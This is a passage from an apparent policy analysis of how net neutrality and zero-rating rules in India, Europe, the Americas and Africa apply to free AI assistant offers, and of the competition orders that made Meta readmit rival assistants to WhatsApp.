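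### Free AI under the Indian rule

TRAI did not write the 2016 rule with AI assistants in mind, but most of its text applies to them easily. The table shows how the wording might apply to several possible offers. It is an interpretation, not a set of rulings by TRAI.

| Offer by an Indian operator | Under the 2016 rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free data for ChatGPT | Prohibited | The price of data depends on the service |
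| Free data for ten named assistants | Prohibited | An eleventh assistant would still cost money |
| A WhatsApp bundle that also covers Meta AI | Prohibited | WhatsApp data would cost less than other data |
| A small free allowance for the whole internet | Allowed | The customer chooses how to use it |
| A free AI subscription, with data charged as usual | Apparently allowed | All data costs the same |
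| An assistant by text message or phone call | Apparently outside the rule | The customer uses no internet data |
| An assistant on the operator's own closed network | Uncertain | TRAI would have to decide whether the aim was evasion |

The subscription bundles from Airtel and Jio fall in the fifth row. A customer pays the same per megabyte to use Perplexity as to use ChatGPT, so the operator has not discriminated in its price for data, and the rule's binding clause refers only to tariffs for data. TRAI's explanation of the rule prohibits arrangements that "in effect make accessing some content cheaper", which could cover a free subscription to a paid AI service, but the explanation's own example is a refund. Indian operators had also bundled subscriptions to Netflix and other streaming services long before they added AI.

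The rule prohibits an operator from waiving the data charge for an assistant's text answers, which is about 0.04 cents a month for a heavy user at Indian prices. It apparently permits the same operator to give away a subscription with a list price of $200 a year, or almost $17 a month. The list price exaggerates the advantage, because most people could use a free version of a rival assistant instead. Even so, a free subscription could influence someone's choice of assistant far more than free data would.

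The last row could become more important as models get cheaper to run. An operator could host an assistant on its own servers and answer questions without sending anything over the internet. It could call this a closed network and charge nothing for the data. That claim would be harder to defend if the assistant searched the web, since some of the data would have come from the internet.

### What lawyers and regulators said in 2025 and 2026

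When Airtel announced its Perplexity deal, The Secretariat wrote that India's net neutrality framework prevents preferential data rates but does not address AI services bundled with general mobile plans. Kalindhi Bhatia, a partner at the law firm BTG Advaya, told the publication that India had no central law on AI or its integration into telecoms, and that the laws on privacy, contracts and liability often fell short. She saw benefits for people who lacked advanced digital tools, but warned that a few big companies could gain too much control over what people see. Mohit Chawdhry, a technology policy specialist, considered the deal neither a revolution nor a trap, but "just marketing".

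Others focused on privacy. The Leaflet's *"Free AI" for data* (2025) argued that customers give up their questions and personal data in exchange for these subscriptions. That concern applies to free assistants generally, but an operator also knows a customer's identity, location and calling patterns. Mint's *India's Telecom-AI Bundles* (2025), republished by the law firm AZB & Partners, warned of what a company could infer by combining the two sets of data. It called for explicit consent before companies train models on customers' data, disclosure of any commercial relationship that influences an assistant's answers, and the extension of TRAI's consumer protection standards to AI providers whose services come with a phone plan.

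The same article argues that an exclusive deal with a large operator could make it nearly impossible for rival assistants to catch up. The Indian figures so far do not support this, since ChatGPT gained far more users than Perplexity while Airtel was giving Perplexity away. The argument is more plausible for a small Indian developer, which has neither ChatGPT's fame nor the money to give away millions of subscriptions. Mint cites a market study by the Competition Commission of India, which named three barriers facing AI start-ups: access to data, the cost of cloud computing and a shortage of skilled people. The article, not the commission, claims that operator bundles make access to data harder.

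A wider definition of net neutrality would cover the bundles. In a submission to TRAI, MediaNama (2023) quoted the computer scientist Vishal Misra's definition, under which internet providers give "no competitive advantage to specific apps/services", whether through pricing or quality. Airtel's deal gave Perplexity such an advantage. But the definition would also seem to rule out the streaming bundles that Indian customers have had for years, so TRAI would have to prohibit those too or explain why AI is different.

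TRAI's main proposal on AI addresses a different problem, which is how operators use AI in their networks and services. It published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026) describes requirements for board-approved policies, human oversight and reports of serious incidents. Operators would be responsible for the results of AI systems they deploy, including those they buy from other companies. The guidelines would clearly cover a model that manages Airtel's 5G traffic or handles its customers' complaints. It is less clear that they would cover a Perplexity subscription, because customers use it for their own purposes and Perplexity runs it. TRAI first asked for comments by 27 November, then extended the deadline, and still lists the consultation as open.

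## Case-by-case review and the courts: Europe, the Americas and Africa

Most governments did not ban content-based pricing outright, as India did. European regulators judged each offer separately until 2021, when the European Union's highest court ruled that free data for chosen apps is illegal in itself. American regulators also reviewed offers one at a time but have since lost that power. Brazil and Colombia let social media bundles spread under laws meant to guarantee equal treatment of internet traffic, although Colombia's constitutional court has now ruled against the bundles. Most African regulators had no net neutrality rule to apply.

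### A European law that did not mention zero-rating

The EU adopted Regulation 2015/2120 in November 2015. It contains no mention of zero-rating, but two of its provisions could cover the practice.

Article 3(2) covers contracts and commercial practices. It allows an operator and a customer to agree on a price, a data volume and a speed, but the agreement must not limit the customer's right to use and provide the content of their choice. Under the preamble, regulators should intervene when the scale of such practices materially reduces users' choice, and should consider how strong the operator and the content companies are in their markets. A regulator relying on this article therefore has to look at an offer's effects.

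Article 3(3) requires operators to "treat all traffic equally", whatever its sender, content or application. They may manage traffic for technical reasons but not for commercial ones. They may block or slow a particular app only to obey the law, protect the network or deal with congestion. A regulator that finds a breach does not have to show that it harmed anyone.

If only Article 3(2) applied to zero-rating, an offer would be legal until a regulator showed that it reduced people's choice. If Article 3(3) applied to the price of data as well as its speed, every zero-rated offer would be illegal.

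### The 2016 criteria

BEREC, the body of EU national telecoms regulators, published guidelines on 30 August 2016, according to RTR, the Austrian regulator. The guidelines treated an offer as clearly illegal if the operator blocked or slowed everything except the free apps once a customer had used up their data. BEREC did not condemn other zero-rating offers because different types "could have different effects on end-users and the open internet", as quoted in Next TV's *EU Releases Net Neutrality Guidelines*.

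For those other offers, BEREC told regulators to weigh the market positions of the operator and the favoured content company, how many customers had taken the offer, and what alternatives they had. Regulators also had to consider whether people were using a narrower range of content and whether the offer would discourage new app makers. BEREC considered free data for every music service less worrying than free data for one. It also reasoned that a free app would influence what customers used more if their data allowance was small, which made the offers that helped poor customers most among the most suspect.

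In 2017 a Rotterdam court set aside the Dutch ban on price differences because it went further than the EU regulation.

BEREC (2019) tried to make the reviews more predictable by including a step-by-step test for zero-rating in an annex to the draft guidelines it put out for comment. By then, zero-rating was common. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works had found 186 offers in Europe that priced data by application, according to Cullen International (2019), a firm that tracks telecoms regulation.

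### Telenor and the end of the data allowance

The first zero-rating case in the EU's highest court came from Hungary. Telenor's MyChat package included 1 gigabyte of data, and the use of six apps, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Viber, did not count toward it. Once a customer had used the gigabyte, Telenor slowed everything except those six apps. Its MyMusic packages gave similar treatment to four music services and six radio services.

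The Hungarian regulator ordered Telenor to end both packages because they broke Article 3(3). Telenor replied that its customers had agreed to the terms, so only Article 3(2) applied. It also argued that, in any case, the regulator had to measure the packages' effect on users before prohibiting them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in *Telenor Magyarország Zrt. v Nemzeti Média- és Hírközlési Hatóság Elnöke* (2020). An operator cannot avoid the duty to treat traffic equally by writing unequal treatment into a customer's contract. Telenor had no technical reason to slow some apps and not others, so its reasons had to be commercial. The court held that slowing apps for commercial reasons is illegal in itself, so a regulator need not assess its effects.

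The court also explained how a package could break Article 3(2). Each contract is likely to increase the use of the free apps and reduce the use of others. As more customers sign up, these small effects are more likely to add up to a serious limit on choice. The regulation protects users, including businesses and non-profit groups that offer content online, so a regulator must consider harm to app makers left out of the package as well as harm to customers.

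The ruling covered packages that combined free data with blocking or slowing. An operator that cut off every app, including the free ones, when the allowance ran out could still argue that regulators had to review its offer case by case. The case also supported TRAI's objection that such reviews take time. The Budapest court referred its questions in September 2018 and waited two years for the answer.

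*Europe gets itself in a tangle over net neutrality*, a commentary on the trade site Telecoms.com, objected that free data within an allowance is a matter of billing, not net neutrality. It added that nobody disputes an operator's right to cut off a metered service when the customer stops paying. But Telenor kept its customers connected and slowed some apps, so it treated some traffic differently from the rest. The billing objection applies much better to the court's next rulings.

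### Vodafone, Telekom Deutschland and the price itself

German courts had asked whether the conditions attached to two zero-rated offers were legal, but had not questioned the free data itself. Vodafone's customers could not use their free data abroad or when sharing their phone's connection with another device. Telekom Deutschland limited video speed for customers who had activated its free streaming option.

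In September 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that an operator that does not count traffic to its partners' apps is distinguishing between kinds of internet traffic for commercial reasons. That breaches the duty of equal treatment in Article 3(3) of the EU's open internet regulation. The breach comes from the free option itself and the incentive it gives customers, so it makes no difference whether other apps still run at full speed after the allowance is used up. Digital Watch's *CJEU rules ‘zero tariff’ violates open internet access regulations* explains how this settled the German courts' questions. The limits on speed, sharing and roaming applied only because customers had activated an illegal option, so they were illegal too.

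The weakness in this reasoning is that Article 3(3) deals with how operators treat traffic, and an operator can send two packets the same way while charging for only one. If every app-specific price breaks Article 3(3), regulators also have little use for the preamble's test of scale and market position. In its favour, the court recognised that a price can steer people as effectively as a slow connection, which was TRAI's main argument in 2016. The effect can be stronger for customers with no money for data.

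In April 2022 the German regulator ordered both companies to stop selling the options by July and to end existing ones by the following March.

### The 2022 guidelines

BEREC then had to rewrite its guidelines. Yettel Hungary (2022), formerly Telenor Hungary, accepted that the draft correctly reflected the rulings. ETNO, GSMA and GIGAEurope (2022), which represent operators, complained that the changes would restrict operators' innovation and new revenue while other internet companies faced no such limits.

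The court had ruled on data that cost nothing, so the remaining dispute was whether an operator could offer a discount, such as charging a tenth of the normal price for a chosen app. epicenter.works' *Response to the public consultation on draft BEREC Guidelines* (2022), which eleven digital rights groups supported, argued that the rulings prohibited every price that depends on the application. BEREC largely agreed. Its report on the consultation (BEREC, 2022) concluded that the rulings made "similar offers" inadmissible as well as zero-rating, but that operators could still vary prices if they treated traffic equally. An operator may therefore sell cheap data at night or give away a small allowance, as long as customers can use it for anything.

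Van Schewick (2022) also addressed free access to public services. *Comment on Draft BEREC Guidelines* has a section on an exception for zero-rating in the public interest, which she discusses alongside the clause that lets operators depart from equal treatment to comply with a law.

### Did zero-rating make data more expensive?

The price of data was another part of the European argument. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the epicenter.works study, *The Net Neutrality Situation in the EU*, as a complete survey of zero-rated offers in Europe, including the apps that benefited. The group then compared the change in mobile data prices across countries, according to when zero-rating was on sale there. PhoneArena's *Report shows that carriers offering data-free content raise prices the next year* gives the results:

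| Zero-rated offers in the country | Change in mobile data prices the next year |
|---|---|
| None in 2014 or 2015 | −8% |
| In 2014 but not in 2015 | −10% |
| In both years | +2% |

If prices in the first and third groups had started at the same level, data would have been about 11% more expensive in the third group a year later (1.02 ÷ 0.92). A plausible reason is that an operator that gives away the most popular apps gains more from them if other data stays expensive, because customers then value the free apps more.

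The study falls well short of proving that zero-rating raises prices, though the American campaign group EFF wrote that it shows zero-rating "conclusively makes broadband more expensive". The three groups contain only about 30 countries in total, and the price changes cover a single year. Operators with few competitors might be more likely both to offer zero-rating and to raise prices. Prices may also have fallen fastest where they had been highest.

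A study by RTR seems to contradict these results. According to Cullen International, the study found that most zero-rated offers covered only social media and chat apps, and that plans with free apps usually included more data, at a lower price per gigabyte, than plans without them. But the free apps usually came with more expensive plans, and large plans tend to cost less per gigabyte anyway. If 2 gigabytes cost €10 and 10 gigabytes cost €20, the larger plan is 60% cheaper per gigabyte whether or not it includes free music.

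Both findings could be right. Within a country, plans with free apps could be the best value even if all plans there cost more than they would without such offers. A better test would track prices in Germany and its neighbours after operators had to withdraw their free options in 2022 and 2023.

### What operators want now

European operators have since put more effort into two other demands. They want certainty that they may sell network slices, like the one behind Airtel's priority plan in India, and they want large content companies to help pay for networks.

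The European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026 that would combine several telecoms laws, including the open internet rules. The main change to those rules would be a procedure for the Commission to clarify how they apply to innovative services, which could help operators sell network slices. The proposal would not by itself bring back free data for chosen apps, because it keeps the duty of equal treatment on which the 2021 rulings rest.

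Latin American operators are asking for looser rules too. *Agenda Colombia* (2026), a list of requests from the regional telecoms association ASIET, calls for net neutrality and price rules that reflect changes in the market, differences between services and the actual cost of providing them. ASIET also objects to operators having heavier duties than the digital platforms they compete with.

### The United States

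In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, banned internet providers from blocking or slowing content and from charging for faster delivery. It did not ban zero-rating, but gave itself the power to review practices that unreasonably interfered with users or with companies trying to reach them. FCC staff used this power to question AT&T's and Verizon's sponsored data programmes, which exempted the companies' own video services from data limits. The staff published their concerns in January 2017, just before a change of president. The agency's new leadership dropped the matter within weeks and repealed the 2015 rules that December.

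The FCC restored similar rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down on 2 January 2025. The judges held that the law classes internet access as an "information service", which the FCC may not regulate as it does telephone companies. They did not consider whether zero-rating is harmful. Courts had earlier accepted the agency's reading of that law, even when it changed with each administration, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what such laws mean. A future FCC therefore cannot bring the rules back unless Congress passes a new law.

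States can still set their own rules. California's 2018 law prohibits providers from accepting payment for zero-rating and from zero-rating only some of the services in a category. An operator there could zero-rate all music services if none of them paid, but could not zero-rate Spotify alone. The law falls between India's rule and the EU's old criteria, because providers can tell in advance what is legal and can still make some free offers.

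### Brazil

Brazil's internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet, requires operators to treat all data packets equally, regardless of content, origin, destination or application. A 2016 decree seems to go further by prohibiting agreements that compromise the open character of internet access or favour an operator's own applications. It also requires commercial offers to preserve a single, open and diverse internet.

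Operators nevertheless sold plans with free WhatsApp and other social apps, and federal prosecutors complained to the competition authority, CADE. In 2017 CADE closed its inquiry into the four largest operators without finding a breach. Its staff accepted that the operators were not blocking or slowing rival apps, and that free data could benefit consumers. The EU's court rejected this billing argument four years later, under a law with much the same wording. CADE has since intervened over AI assistants in WhatsApp, but that case concerns Meta's terms for rival companies, not the price of data.

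In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled on the Marco Civil and made platforms more responsible for what their users post. The ruling concerned a different article and did not change how the law treats zero-rating.

*Beyond ‘zero sum’*, a 2019 article on Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa, defends judging offers in context. Its author argues that regulators could accept some zero-rating as a short-term way to get more people online, if they first weigh what makes an offer more or less harmful in their own country. This would suit places where some people have no other access. But a temporary permission also needs an end date and somebody to enforce it, and CADE's decision provided neither.

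### Colombia

A 2011 Colombian law also banned discrimination between kinds of content, but it let operators tailor offers to market segments according to how people use the internet. Under the law, these offers did not count as discrimination. Social bundles were therefore legal whatever their effects, which left the regulator little to review.

Ana Bejarano Ricaurte, Emmanuel Vargas Penagos and Vanessa López Ochoa challenged that sentence in November 2021. The digital rights group Fundación Karisma (2022) asked the court to keep the sentence but read into it limits on exclusive deals, sponsored data and operators' own content.

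In *Sentencia C-206/25* (2025), announced on 29 May 2025, Colombia's Corte Constitucional struck out the whole sentence, holding that it violated freedom of expression and media pluralism. The court reasoned that operators were favouring content for commercial reasons and that users were drawn to the apps that seemed free. This concentrated traffic on a few large companies and left out start-ups and non-commercial speakers.

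Defenders of the bundles had argued that people can share any content in a messaging app. The court answered that a person whose plan covers only that app can receive a claim for free but must pay to check it elsewhere. The court did not consider AI assistants, but a person whose plan covers only an assistant must likewise pay to check its answers elsewhere.

The judges also found no conclusive evidence that ending the offers would leave poor users offline or raise their costs. Zero-rated plans were not always the cheapest, and sometimes pushed up the price of data. The court rejected the argument that part of the internet is better than none, because accepting it would make people's rights depend on their income.

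The most direct evidence on the other side was probably Sayer's study of Free Basics in Colombia, which found a large increase in home internet access but had serious flaws. Because the challenged sentence limited a fundamental right, the majority applied a strict test that required its defenders to show that the benefits justified the limits. If the challengers had instead been required to prove harm, the same thin evidence might have been enough to save the sentence.

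Three judges dissented, writing that the sentence allowed many kinds of offer and did not mention zero-rating, so the regulator should have examined suspect plans individually. They argued that flexible plans help poor people get online, and that the majority had treated a question about markets as one about speech. An app for ordering food or checking the weather, for example, carries few opinions. This is a good objection to the breadth of the majority's reasoning, but a weaker one to its treatment of social bundles, since people use Facebook and WhatsApp for news and politics.

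Operators may still vary prices by volume or speed, sell cheap plans to students or vulnerable people, and give away extra data for general use. An open letter published by epicenter.works before the ruling argued that operators could afford such giveaways, since every free zero-rated offer proves they can carry the same amount of data for the same users without restrictions. That is true of the cost of carrying the data, but an operator also loses sales when customers use free data for things they would otherwise have paid for, and it may lose more from 30 free megabytes for any purpose than from 30 for Instagram alone.

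The ruling takes effect one year after the court publishes its full text. CRC's *Borrador Agenda Regulatoria 2026-2027*, a draft work plan presented by the Colombian communications regulator in late 2025, noted that the text was still unpublished and set no dates for new rules. The old sentence would therefore stay in force until at least late 2026, about five years after the challenge began.

### Why Free Basics met so little resistance in Africa

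Free Basics was still running in much of Africa three years after India's ban, and no African regulator had imposed a similar ban. Egypt's dispute with Facebook was reportedly about surveillance, not prices.

One reason is that few African countries had a net neutrality law when the service arrived. But India had no such law either, so there must be other reasons. TRAI used its existing powers over operators' prices, and many African regulators also approve tariffs or promotions.

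Politics explains more. Indian campaigners had turned Free Basics into a national controversy. Nothias found that Facebook expanded more quietly in Africa and built closer relations with civil society groups. Digital rights groups there were also busy with government censorship of websites and internet shutdowns, which they saw as a more urgent threat. From July 2018, Uganda's government made social media more expensive than other content by charging people 200 shillings (about 5 US cents) a day to use Facebook, WhatsApp and similar apps.

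African regulators hear more complaints about high prices than about anything else, and free data looked like a partial answer. Where Airtel carried Free Basics, a regulator could also see the offer as helping a challenger operator. South Africa has gone further and uses operators' licences to require free access to some public websites.

Operators' promises have not made up for the lack of regulatory action. Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies commit to net neutrality while ignoring the hazards of zero rating* criticises companies that promise to treat traffic equally but also sell zero-rated plans. The lack of a regulatory challenge is weak evidence of whether Free Basics did harm, because a regulator who never opens a case does not collect the usage figures needed to judge one.

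### One AI plan under each set of rules

Suppose an operator with a quarter of the market sells 2 gigabytes a month and does not count data used by one AI assistant toward that limit. The operator does not own the assistant, and the assistant's maker pays it nothing. In version A, all data access, including the assistant, stops when the customer has used the 2 gigabytes. In version B, the assistant keeps working. The table is an interpretation of the rules, since none of these authorities has ruled on such a plan.

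| Rules | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2016 guidelines and 2020 ruling | Regulator weighs the effects | Prohibited |
| EU, since September 2021 | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| US, 2015 order | Legal unless the FCC objects | Legal unless the FCC objects |
| US, federal rules in 2026 | Legal | Legal |
| California | Prohibited: one service in a category | Prohibited: one service in a category |
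| Brazil | Probably legal, after CADE's decision | Probably legal, but less certain |
| Colombia, under the 2011 law | Legal | Legal |
| Colombia, once the ruling applies | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| African countries with no net neutrality rule | Legal | Legal |

India's ban covers both versions. A free subscription to the same assistant, with data charged as usual, would probably not break the EU's duty of equal treatment, but a regulator could examine it under Article 3(2) if enough customers took it.

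Version A hardly matters for a text assistant, because the heavy user in the earlier examples would use only about a quarter of one percent of the allowance on it. A regulator who weighed the effects would have little reason to object. Version B matters much more, because the assistant becomes the only thing a customer without money can open. Free access helps most at that point, but the customer is also least able to try a rival or check an answer. The distinction that the EU abandoned in 2021 therefore fits text assistants better than it fitted music or video.

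An operator could offer much of the benefit of version B without choosing an assistant by slowing all traffic to 64 kilobits a second, instead of stopping it, when the allowance runs out. An answer from any text assistant, at 8 kilobytes including app traffic, would arrive about one second after the model had written it. The average web page from the Sierra Leone study would take more than five minutes, so customers would still have a reason to buy data. The EU's rules allow this because the operator treats all apps alike, and Colombia's court listed plans that differ by speed among the offers that remain legal. Using the full speed for an hour a day would take about 29 megabytes, slightly less than the 30 that Telkom gives its South African customers for Instagram.

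## Ordering a messaging app to admit rival assistants

Net neutrality rules bind phone operators, so they do not limit what the owner of a messaging app may do. In October 2025 Meta barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp and kept its own, Meta AI. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil, the European Union and Türkiye then ordered Meta to let rivals back in. It now admits them in 32 countries, none of them in Africa or South Asia.

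### How assistants got onto WhatsApp

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through the business API, which connects their own software to the app. An airline can use it to answer questions about baggage, and an AI company can use it to offer an assistant as a contact. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. According to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, Schrepel's (2026) analysis of the European decision, the main assistants to join were Luzia in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025.

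A business that wants to start a conversation on WhatsApp must use a message template and usually pays Meta to deliver it. When a user writes first, the business has 24 hours to reply in its own words, and each new message from the user restarts that period. Meta stopped charging for these replies in November 2024. A shop would typically still buy some marketing messages, but an assistant only replies to users, so it could run on WhatsApp without paying Meta anything.

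### The October 2025 terms

On 15 October 2025 Meta prohibited "AI Providers" from offering their technology through the API when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". The clause, which 9to5Mac reproduced, let Meta decide at its "sole discretion" who counted as a provider and what counted as primary. It applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones.

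Companies could keep using AI for customer support, as Pinsent Masons (2025) noted. An airline's chatbot could therefore run on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT.

### From a ban to a fee

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms, and in December it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply until an investigation ends (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*).

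The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The complainants included The Interaction Company of California, which makes the assistant Poke, and the French start-up Agentik, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections (the formal case against the company) and said it intended to impose interim measures.

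Meta replied on 2 March. Two days later it replaced the ban with a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 for each message an assistant sent, depending on the user's country. DevStyleR, citing Reuters, reports that Meta offered this paid access in Europe for one year.

For the heavy user in the earlier examples, who gets 600 text answers a month, an AI company would owe Meta between €29 and €79 a month:

600 × €0.0490 = €29.40

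600 × €0.1323 = €79.38

That assumes one message per answer, and Meta would charge three times for an answer sent in three parts. In the Sierra Leone study, running the model cost about $0.0003 an answer in 2024, so even the lowest fee was more than 150 times the cost of the answer. A user who asked three questions a month would cost the assistant's provider only 15 to 40 cents. But the people who relied on the assistant most would cost the provider the most, and few of them would pay €29 a month for a service they could get more cheaply in another app.

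On 15 April the Commission sent supplementary objections. It treated the fee as equivalent to the ban and added Italy to its case, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Meta argued its case at a hearing on 5 May, then dropped the fee for one month from 13 May while it discussed a settlement with the Commission. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies.

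The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of a year's turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under current EU law, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

### The legal test

To impose interim measures, the European Commission had to find that Meta appeared to be breaking competition law, and that competition would suffer serious and irreparable harm if nothing changed before a final ruling. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that WhatsApp appeared to have dominated consumer messaging in the area since at least January 2023, and that Meta appeared to be abusing that position by shutting rivals out.

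The second finding depends on which of two legal tests applies. Since Bronner, a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, EU law has rarely required a dominant company to share something it built. A rival generally has to show that it cannot do without the infrastructure and has no substitute. Meta would have a good chance of winning under that test, because people can download ChatGPT or open it in a browser.

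In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto software for cars, the EU's highest court held that this strict condition does not apply to a platform developed for other companies to use. The Commission applied that ruling to WhatsApp. According to Schrepel, the Commission found that Meta had developed the API for outside companies and opened it to them, so rivals did not have to show that they could not manage without it.

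Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites the Android Auto ruling. In this case, the Commission used past access to help decide which test applied, whereas in earlier cases where a dominant company cut off a customer, it considered past supply within the stricter test. Schrepel also found no earlier order of this kind that set the price at zero.

*Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, does not accept that the stricter test has gone away. It argues that the final decision will depend on whether rivals need the API or merely find it attractive. It also cites a 2001 case against the data company IMS Health, in which the court suspended the Commission's interim measures within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

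The Commission saw the matter as urgent because the market for assistants was growing quickly and small companies could still challenge large ones. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, warned that the market might have "tipped" by the time an investigation ended. Developments in India give some reason to doubt this prediction for ChatGPT, the largest assistant. Meta has barred ChatGPT from WhatsApp there since January 2026, yet OpenAI says its Indian audience doubled between January and November. A start-up without ChatGPT's fame would find it much harder to persuade people to install another app.

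### Meta's defence

Meta's main factual reply, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*, was that the Commission "incorrectly assumes the WhatsApp Business API is a key distribution channel for these chatbots". The Indian figures support this for ChatGPT. They provide little evidence about Luzia or Poke, and even less about people whose phone plan covers WhatsApp but not the rest of the internet.

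Meta also argued that assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected this as a reason to exclude them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which reported the release of the full decision on 20 October. Assistants may well send far more messages than an ordinary shop does, and voice and pictures use much more capacity than text. But Meta was willing to carry the same messages for a fee, which suggests it had the capacity or could add it. It could also have limited how many messages each company sent.

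Meta's third argument, in a statement quoted by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), was that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for nothing. The company called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay."

When Meta made that complaint in June, the companies it mentioned also paid nothing for replies, although many bought marketing messages, which helped cover the cost of the system. The complaint is stronger now, because on 1 October Meta began charging businesses for replies after the first 1,000 a month, while the order keeps replies free for general-purpose assistants in Europe. A busy restaurant in Lyon now pays to answer its customers on WhatsApp, while OpenAI still replies to its users there for free. Meta created this difference by introducing the charge while the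 order was in force, but a permanent rule that exempted only AI companies would be hard to defend.

A zero price makes more sense as a temporary measure, because it restores the old terms and means the Commission doesn't have to work out a fair fee in a few months. If Meta still wants to charge, the final decision will have to address what fee is fair.

Dominant companies usually also argue that a duty to share discourages investment. The Commission answered that Meta could not rely on this argument because it had already decided to invest and to open the API. That is reasonable for WhatsApp, but it could make other companies more cautious about opening their platforms, because a company that never admits rivals has a better chance of staying under the stricter test than one that admits them and later excludes them.

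Meta filed an appeal at the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not by itself suspend an order, and Meta's published prices still show free access across the area.

### Brazil's order and the daily fine

In November 2025, the companies behind Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, which had earlier accepted free WhatsApp plans. They argued that WhatsApp is so widely used in Brazil that the ban could close the market for assistants in messaging apps. In January 2026, CADE's investigating office opened an inquiry and told Meta to suspend the new terms. A federal court then suspended that order.

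CADE's Tribunal, which decides appeals within the authority, unanimously upheld the order on 4 March. Meta had argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp and that their developers did not depend on the app. CADE replied that excluding every outside assistant was disproportionate and that temporarily keeping the old terms would not seriously harm Meta.

A week later, Meta began to charge assistants for each message they sent to Brazilian numbers. It argued that the order only prohibited excluding them, and that the fee was reasonable and in line with other platforms' prices. The price comparison has some basis, since the European version of the fee began close to the median bulk price of an SMS in countries where many phones have no internet. But SMS prices have also led developers in those countries to shelve services.

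In April the Tribunal ruled that restoring the old conditions meant restoring free access. CADE kept a daily fine of 250,000 reais, roughly $50,000, in place until Meta complied. Meta's price list still showed the Brazilian charge on 15 October. If the fine had run every day from 23 April, when CADE announced the ruling, it would have reached about 44 million reais by then.

The size of the penalty may explain why Meta behaved differently in Europe. With Meta's annual revenue at roughly $200 billion, the maximum European penalty would be about $27 million a day, more than 500 times the Brazilian fine. Meta may also have thought its legal position was stronger in Brazil, because CADE's first order did not mention fees.

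### What the orders achieved

The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) closed that gap by requiring Meta to admit outside assistants on conditions that do not make their services harder to provide in practice or "economically". The authority made the decision on 14 May, after Meta had replaced bans with fees elsewhere, and gave Meta one month to comply after receiving the full reasons. Meta opened WhatsApp to outside assistants in Türkiye on 15 October and has not charged for access.

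The dates of access below come from Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

| Place | Order | Paid access | Free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2025 | From 16 February 2026 | Since 13 May 2026 |
| Rest of the European Economic Area | 9 June 2026 | From 11 March 2026 | Since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | January 2026, upheld 4 March | Since 11 March 2026 | None by 15 October 2026 |
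| Türkiye | 14 May 2026 | None | Since 15 October 2026 |

Across most of Europe, existing assistants lost free access for almost four months, and newcomers waited seven months from the day Meta changed its terms. This is fast for competition law, where full investigations often take years. Meta made much of the change before the final order, replacing the ban with a fee after the Commission's first objections and dropping the fee after the second set. The credible threat of an order was therefore enough to make Meta change its policy twice, although the June order stopped it from reversing course when the free month ended.

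Ribera named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as assistants that people had been able to use on WhatsApp. Meta's list shows where assistants may operate, but not which ones returned or how many people got their assistant back. Returning is risky for their makers because the General Court could annul the order, and Meta could then remove the assistants again. OpenAI has less reason to take that risk than the maker of a small assistant that depends on messaging apps, since ChatGPT's users can stay in its own app.

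A researcher could measure the orders' effect by messaging each assistant every month from French, Brazilian and Turkish phone numbers, and by asking the companies how many users they had before and after the ban. If only the largest companies came back, the orders would have done little for the start-ups they were meant to protect.

### Africa and South Asia

Meta now allows general-purpose assistants on the business API only "where Meta is legally required to permit this use case", which it lists as Brazil, Türkiye and the 30 countries of the European Economic Area. The rules depend on the user's phone number, so the European order does not help a student with a Nigerian, Kenyan, Indian or Pakistani number, who cannot use ChatGPT through the API.

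The orders therefore apply mainly where rivals need WhatsApp least. Most Europeans can afford the data to download another assistant. In Sierra Leone, the download alone could cost as much as 20 months of text answers. Someone whose only data is a WhatsApp bundle could not open a rival's app or website. If Meta AI is available in their country and the bundle covers it, it may be the only general-purpose assistant they can reach. This is the closest that AI assistants come to the old criticism of Free Basics, because the operator's pricing confines people to an app whose owner bans rival assistants. The number of people in this position is unknown.

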